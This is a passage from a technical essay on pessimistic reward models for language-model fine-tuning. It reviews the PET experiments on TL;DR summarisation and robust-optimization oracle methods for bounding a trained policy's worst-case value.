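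The same ties cause problems for stochastic gradient descent. Xu and colleagues justify their gradient step by arguing that the effect of the reward on the policy drops out because the policy is already optimal. This holds where the best policy changes smoothly, but the best achievable value is not differentiable at a tie. In the two-response example with greedy policies, a step of 0.02 takes the reward from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) and back, and the best policy flips each time. A mixture of the policies from all rounds would guarantee 0.5, by the argument of the previous section, but PET keeps only the last reward and trains a new policy on it.

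### What PET's experiments show

Xu and colleagues tested PET on TL;DR, a data set of online posts with human-written summaries. The policy and the reward model each had about 1 billion parameters. They trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the ordinary reward and on the pessimistic one. A larger language model then judged whether each policy's summaries were better than the human ones. The starting model's summaries were judged better 25.6% of the time.

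| Reward | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, PPO on the ordinary reward left the model much worse than it started, while PPO on the pessimistic reward reached 40.8%. Fine-tuning the reward therefore removed most of the errors that PPO would otherwise have exploited, even though the policy was far from the reference. It also improved best-of-64 sampling from 32.0% to 39.2%. These results are strong evidence that a pessimistic reward trained before the policy can be useful.

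The evidence that dropping the penalty helps is weaker. PPO on the ordinary reward with a KL penalty won 40.2% of the time, almost as often as PET. Over two random seeds, the averages were 41.4% and 40.5%. In a direct comparison, the judge preferred PET's summaries 57.2% of the time. Adding the penalty to training on the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate to 36.0%, but the reported setup used only one penalty weight, 0.05, and a smaller one might have lowered it less. RPO, which has both a KL penalty and a pessimistic term, won 34.0% of the time, below DPO's 38.8%, so a proof for the exact solution didn't predict the ranking.

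None of these results tests the theorem, which covers best-of-64 policies. Their KL divergence from the base model is at most log 64, or about 4.2, while the PPO policy's divergence from the reference was 114. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the base and reference policies are the same model at different sampling temperatures, but the PPO policy is clearly not the kind the theorem covers.

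A high win rate, like the success rates of APPO and MCP, doesn't show that the worst case is good. The experiments measure performance under one judge's preferences, while the guarantee concerns every reward that fits the data.

As further evidence for the first stage, Xu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned reward predicts the comparisons about as well as the ordinary one. They infer that it is the most pessimistic reward with such a low prediction loss. This follows if the reward exactly minimises the training objective with the policy held fixed. But a reward that training had only partly lowered could predict the comparisons equally well, so we can't tell from the prediction loss how much lower the policy's value could go.

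## How can the gap be measured or bounded for a trained policy?

After training, the developer has a policy π̂ and its reported value V(π̂). Because the policy no longer changes, the developer can search for its worst reward for much longer than was possible during a single training update. Every reward r in R satisfies J(π̂, r) ≥ J_min(π̂), so the lowest value found so far is an upper bound on the exact pessimistic value, and the search can bound the inner gap only from below. If V(π̂) is 0.30 and a longer search finds a reward in R with a value of 0.12, the gap is at least 0.18. If the longer search finds nothing below 0.30, the gap may be zero, or both searches may have missed a reward with a lower value.

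The reward that gives the policy a value of 0.12 shows that 0.30 is not the worst case, so the pessimistic argument no longer supports 0.30 as a lower bound on the policy's true value. The true value may still be 0.30 or higher, because the true reward may give the policy a higher value than this one does.

The same asymmetry appears in engineering. Kuchlbauer, Liers and Stingl, in *Outer Approximation for Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Robust Optimization*, plan gas networks whose pressures must stay within limits for every plausible demand. Any choice of compressors and valves that their approximate search rejects is certainly infeasible, but one that it accepts may still break the limits by up to the search's tolerance.

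### Exact and approximate oracles

Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, studied decisions that must satisfy their constraints for every allowed value of some uncertain parameters. They call finding the worst-case parameters pessimization, and the procedure that does it a pessimizing oracle. Like an adversary, an oracle may be exact or approximate, but it always returns parameters from the allowed set.

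Their method alternates in the same way as Regan and Boutilier's exact one. It finds the best decision for a finite list of parameter values, then adds any values the oracle finds that violate a constraint. In the four-action example, with the likelihood set of the first section and a list that starts with the fitted reward, the method needs three rounds:

| Round | Newest reward on the list | Action chosen | Value on the list | Exact worst value |
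|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u = 2, w = 0.10 | A | 2.10 | −1.93 |
| 2 | u = −2, w = 0.07 | D | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 3 | u = 2, w = 0.05 | D | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In every round, the last two columns bracket the best exact pessimistic value any policy can reach. The value on the list is at least this best value, because a minimum over part of R cannot be below the minimum over all of R, and the chosen policy's exact worst value can't exceed it by definition. Mutapcic and Boyd prove a more general bracket, whose width is the largest constraint violation times a known constant. In the max-min problem that constant can be 1, because the developer can lower the value claimed for the policy.

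With an approximate oracle, only the upper end of the bracket remains valid, because the rewards on the list still belong to R. The worst value found for the chosen policy may be too high to serve as a lower bound. The method can also stop too soon, as Regan and Boutilier's method can when it uses their relaxation.

Mutapcic and Boyd acknowledge that, with an approximate oracle, they cannot say that their method solves the robust problem, or even determine for certain whether a given decision satisfies the constraints. They can only say that the method would have solved the problem if the oracle had been exact. Many oracles have an effort setting, such as the number of random starting points. As a practical remedy, Mutapcic and Boyd suggest using the maximum effort for the check that decides whether to stop.

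One of their examples shows such a check. A force must bring two masses connected by springs and dampers to a target state, although six physical constants are each known only to within an interval. The oracle tries all 64 combinations of the constants' extreme values. The worst deviation from the target that it finds is 0.68 for a force designed without regard to the uncertainty, and 0.15 for the force the method produces after six rounds. Mutapcic and Boyd then ran local searches from the 64 combinations and tried 100,000 random values of the constants. They found no larger deviation and concluded that their oracle was very likely exact, though they could not claim that it was.

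That conclusion is reasonable for six constants, but the same check would be much weaker evidence for a reward model. If 100,000 independent random points contain no worse case, then with 95% confidence the worse cases fill less than 0.003% of the volume. A box of that volume can still span about 18% of each constant's range in six dimensions, and 99% of each range in 1,000 dimensions. The check also doesn't limit how bad the missed cases are.

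The list method usually needs few rounds. Mutapcic and Boyd typically needed about ten, although the bound in their convergence proof grows exponentially with the number of decision variables. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) also reports that such methods often get close to the optimum in very few rounds, but warns that the growing list can limit the size of the problems they handle. For a language model, every round means training a policy against the whole list. Starting each round from the previous solution reduces the work; in one of Mutapcic and Boyd's tests, it cut the total for 20 rounds from 622 solver steps to 124.

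### Bounds from the safe side

A search gives a lower bound on J_min if the developer knows how far above J_min its result can be. Take the one-unit network from the second section, with reward −max(0, θz − 1), θ between 0 and 3, and a policy whose responses have z = 1. The policy's value changes by at most as much as θ does. If the developer tries 31 equally spaced points from θ = 0 to θ = 3, the lowest value found is −2. Every θ in the range is within 0.05 of one of these points, so J_min is at least −2.05.

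Mutapcic and Boyd use this idea to design an antenna array whose antennas may be slightly out of place. Their oracle tries 36 phases of the combined signal and takes the largest gain. Multiplying that gain by 1 + (π/36)² gives an upper bound on the true worst case, so the oracle's error is at most 0.76%. The approach works because only the phase needs a grid, whereas a grid over ten network weights with 31 values each would have about 800 trillion points.

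A more general lower bound moves the limit on the misfit into the objective. As before, m(r) is the amount by which r's log-likelihood falls short of the best, and R contains the rewards in the class G with m(r) ≤ ζ. For any multiplier λ ≥ 0,

min over r in G of { J(π, r) + λ · (m(r) − ζ) } ≤ J_min(π).

This Lagrangian bound holds because m(r) − ζ is zero or negative at the worst reward in R. The expression in braces is therefore at most J_min(π) at that reward, and its minimum over all of G is no higher. The proof for the penalty form in the third section starts from the same inequality but drops the misfit of the returned reward, so the reported value can be too high by up to λζ. A developer who has the exact minimiser can keep both terms and obtain a valid lower bound.

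For example, suppose the reward errors e fill a ball of radius 1 and the policy is described by a unit vector x. The exact worst case lowers the policy's value by 1. The Lagrangian version minimises eᵀx + λ(‖e‖² − 1) over all e, inside the ball or not. The minimum is at e = −x/(2λ), and the resulting penalty is

1/(4λ) + λ.

The bound is exactly 1 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.25 and λ = 1 it is 1.25, which is larger than necessary. Every λ above zero gives a finite, valid bound, so the developer can try several values and keep the smallest bound.

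The best multiplier λ depends on the policy, and a multiplier tuned on one policy can make the bound useless for another. For the second section's ellipsoid of radius ρ, the penalty is s(π)²/(4λ) + λρ², where s(π) measures how poorly the data cover the policy. This equals the exact penalty ρ·s(π) when λ = s(π)/(2ρ). In the four-action example with ρ = 4, the best multiplier for A is about 1/8. Using it for D gives a penalty of 2.0 instead of 0.04, which reduces the lower bound on D's value from 0.06 to −1.9.

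When the reward class and the misfit are convex, as for linear rewards with a likelihood set, the best multiplier makes the bound exact. *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Tian and Zeng, 2026) describes replacing the inner problem with its dual as the predominant approach when the adversary chooses a probability distribution, and notes that this typically requires regularity conditions.

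Without convexity, the Lagrangian bound can be far below the exact pessimistic value, even with the best multiplier. Suppose ζ = 1 and the class contains three rewards. The fitted reward gives the policy a value of 0 and has no misfit. A second reward gives −1 and has a misfit of 1, so it is just inside R. A third gives −10 but has a misfit of 2, so it is outside R. The exact pessimistic value is therefore −1. The Lagrangian bound is the lowest of −λ, −1 and −10 + λ, and its highest value is −5, at λ = 5.

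A more serious obstacle for neural rewards is that the Lagrangian bound requires a global minimum, so the penalized objective still needs an exact search. In the one-unit network, every θ fits the data equally well, so m(r) is zero everywhere. With λ = 0.1 and ζ = 3, gradient descent from θ = 0.5 does not move and returns −0.3. A developer who treated −0.3 as a certificate would believe that the policy's value is at least that under every plausible reward, but the value is −2 at θ = 3.

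The other safe option is to give the adversary a larger set that is easier to search, such as the intervals in the second section. Diehl's *Robust Optimization* describes such conservative approximations as a realistic aim for hard problems. A decision that satisfies the approximate constraints also satisfies the original ones, but the stricter constraints may rule out some good decisions.

### An oracle that returns a bound as well

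The most useful adversary would return a plausible reward together with a proof of how far it can be from the worst one. Oustry and Cerulli (2025), in *Convex semi-infinite programming algorithms with inexact separation oracles*, analysed the list method with such an oracle. In their problems, a decision x must satisfy G(x, y) ≤ 0 for every y in some set, and φ(x) is the largest value of G(x, y) over that set. The oracle returns an allowed y and an upper bound on φ(x), and the two differ by at most δ·|φ(x)|. (Here δ is a fixed fraction below 1 and not the inner gap δ(π).)

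To apply this to rewards, we can look for the policy closest to the reference policy in KL divergence that has value at least v under every reward in R. The constraint is then v − J(π, r) ≤ 0 for every r in R, and φ is the amount by which the policy's value under the worst reward falls short of v. If the oracle returns a reward under which the policy's value is 0.18, and a proof that the value is at least 0.15 under every reward in R, the inner gap is at most 0.03.

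Oustry and Cerulli prove that after k rounds, the objective is within

constant / ( (1 − δ)² · (k + 2) )

of its optimum. With δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1.2 times as large as with an exact oracle, so reaching a given accuracy takes up to about 1.2 times as many rounds. With δ = 0.5 the factor is 4, and with δ = 0.9 it is 100. The constant depends on the solution of the dual problem, which isn't known in advance, so the theorem gives a rate but no usable number of rounds.

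The theorem assumes that the objective is strongly convex and the constraint linear in the decision, and that some decision satisfies every constraint with a margin. If the policy is a table of response probabilities, the KL objective is strongly convex and J is linear. The third condition holds if some policy is worth more than v under every reward in R. The adversary's problem doesn't have to be convex, so R could contain neural rewards. But the theorem also assumes that an oracle with a proven relative gap exists, and that assumption fails for neural rewards.

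Until the method converges, its decisions can violate the constraint. In the reward problem, the policy in an early round looks closer to the reference than any policy that meets the target could be, because the list doesn't yet contain the rewards under which it falls short. Oustry and Cerulli show that the smallest violation among the first k rounds also shrinks in proportion to 1/k. If the method stops when the oracle finds a shortfall of at most ε, the true shortfall is at most ε/(1 − δ). With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the policy is worth at least v − 0.02.

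A second algorithm in the paper avoids these violations. In each round, it computes one decision that satisfies the constraints on the list and another that satisfies a stricter version of all the constraints, penalizing the distance between them. It builds the stricter constraints from a convex relaxation of the adversary's problem and uses the oracle's upper bounds to loosen them over time. The decisions that satisfy the stricter constraints are always feasible and converge to the optimum.

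The relaxation requires the adversary's objective and constraints to be quadratic. The two-weight network from the second section qualifies, since its reward is p·q·z and the data restrict p·q to between 1 and 2. The relaxation treats the product p·q as a single variable, which makes the problem convex and, in this case, is exact. A network with more layers multiplies more weights together, so the problem is no longer quadratic.

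### Precision only where it is needed

Proving that a reward is the worst takes much more work than finding one that is bad enough. In *Approximate cutting plane approaches for exact solutions to robust optimization problems*, Pätzold and Schöbel (2020) therefore run the worst-case search only until it can improve the current solution. Pätzold described the rule in an earlier talk, *Iterative Approaches for Exact Solutions to Robust Optimization Problems* (2018), as stopping the solver once it finds a solution whose value exceeds a set bound. The method still converges to an optimal solution. Pätzold and Schöbel found that it takes more rounds than the exact method but becomes more efficient when the worst-case problem is hard.

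Stopping the search early saves work only on policies that the developer rejects. In the four-action example, gradient descent takes 40 steps to reach A's worst value, but after 21 steps A's value is already below D's worst value of 0.05, so the developer can reject A and stop. To accept D, the developer has to show that no reward in R gives it a value below 0.05, which requires a full search or a lower bound.

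Kuchlbauer, Liers and Stingl, in *Adaptive bundle methods for nonlinear robust optimization*, limit the adversary's error to a constant times the distance between the new candidate and the current best decision. A rough worst case is enough while the two are far apart, and the required precision rises as they get closer. The method then reaches a point where small changes barely improve the worst case, up to an error proportional to the constant.

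In a small test problem where the best decision is 0.50, the method stopped at 0.33 on average when the constant was set too large, at 1. It had accepted an inaccurate worst case for its current decision, so the slope there pointed the wrong way. When the method re-evaluated the current decision more precisely as new candidates came close to it, it reached 0.50, but tried 99 candidates instead of 33. For a trained policy, this suggests using the most accurate worst-case search on the checkpoint that currently looks best.

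Kuchlbauer and colleagues also measure the adversary's error after each search. They replace the difficult equations of a gas network with a piecewise linear relaxation, whose worst case is at least as bad as the true one. They then compute the exact outcome for the scenario the relaxation found, which is at most as bad as the true worst case. The error is at most the difference between these two values, and they refine the relaxation only if that difference is too large. In their tests, the error bound they had proved in advance was usually much looser than necessary. Most of the running time still went into solving the adversary's problem, although the largest network had only 134 nodes.

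### Checking a trained policy

None of these methods gives a certificate for a large neural reward model, but a developer can still use Mutapcic and Boyd's final check if they freeze the policy first. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* points out that an adversary can guarantee a nearly worst answer only if it knows the current decision, so a reward found for an earlier version of the policy doesn't count as a full search for the final policy.

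The developer then restarts the adversary from several points, such as the fitted reward, the last reward from training, the members of an ensemble and reward models trained from new random weights. A restart counts only if the reward it returns belongs to R, which the developer can check with one pass over the preference data. The developer should estimate the policy's value under that reward on responses that the adversary did not use in the search. With 1,000 fresh responses and the standard error of 0.03 from the second section, a drop of 0.18 is clear evidence of a gap, but a drop of 0.03 is not.

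Random restarts also support a limited statistical claim. If 20 independent restarts all fail to find a lower value, then with 95% confidence fewer than 14% of random starts would lead to one. But if only one start in a million leads to a lower value, all 20 restarts would almost certainly miss it.

Next, the developer increases the number of steps, for instance by doubling it several times, and plots the lowest value found against the number of steps. In the four-action example, A's curve would keep falling until step 40, while D's would be flat after the first step. If a curve is still falling, the search has not finished and the true worst value is lower than the latest point. A flat curve is less conclusive, because the search may be stuck, as it is in the one-unit network.

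Because a flat curve is ambiguous, the developer should also test the adversary on a problem with a known answer. Mutapcic and Boyd used a problem with 50 variables and 100 constraints, each with its own ellipsoid of uncertain coefficients, because a formula gives the worst case. They limited their approximate oracle to a relative accuracy of 10% and plotted the violation it found next to the true one. For a reward model, the developer can run the adversary on the last layer alone and compare its result with the ellipsoid formula from the second section. If the adversary achieves only 60% of the possible reduction there, the developer has little reason to trust its result for the whole network.

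Passing the linear test shows that the step size and budget are adequate for a convex problem, but it can't reveal local minima. A harder test uses a planted reward. The developer trains a reward model that fits the comparisons well enough to belong to R but strongly penalises some common feature of the policy's responses, such as lists. If the policy's value under this reward is −0.40, the exact pessimistic value is at most −0.40. An adversary that returns −0.10 without access to the planted reward therefore has a gap of at least 0.30. Passing this test shows only that the adversary can find rewards at least as bad as the planted one.

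The choice among checkpoints should come after these tests, since choosing by the reported value favours the policies with the largest gaps. Suppose three checkpoints give the following results:

| Checkpoint | Reported in training | Lowest value, 10 times the effort | Lowest value, 100 times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Middle | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Late | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.15 |

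The late checkpoint has the highest reported value, but its inner gap is at least 0.60 and its curve is still falling. The developer can also evaluate every checkpoint under the rewards found for the others. All of these rewards belong to R, so each gives an upper bound on every checkpoint's worst-case value. Evaluating a reward also takes far less computation than finding one. If none of these rewards lowers the value of either earlier checkpoint, the middle checkpoint is the best candidate.

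Choosing the middle checkpoint for its score of 0.21 again favours a policy whose worst reward the search may have missed, so the checkpoint needs one more search with new starting points and a fresh batch. If that search finds nothing lower, the developer can report that the checkpoint's inner gap is at least 0.10, up to sampling error, and that no search has found a plausible reward that gives it a value below 0.21. To guarantee a minimum value, the developer would need a lower bound from a solver with a known error or, if rewards are linear in known features, from the ellipsoid formula.
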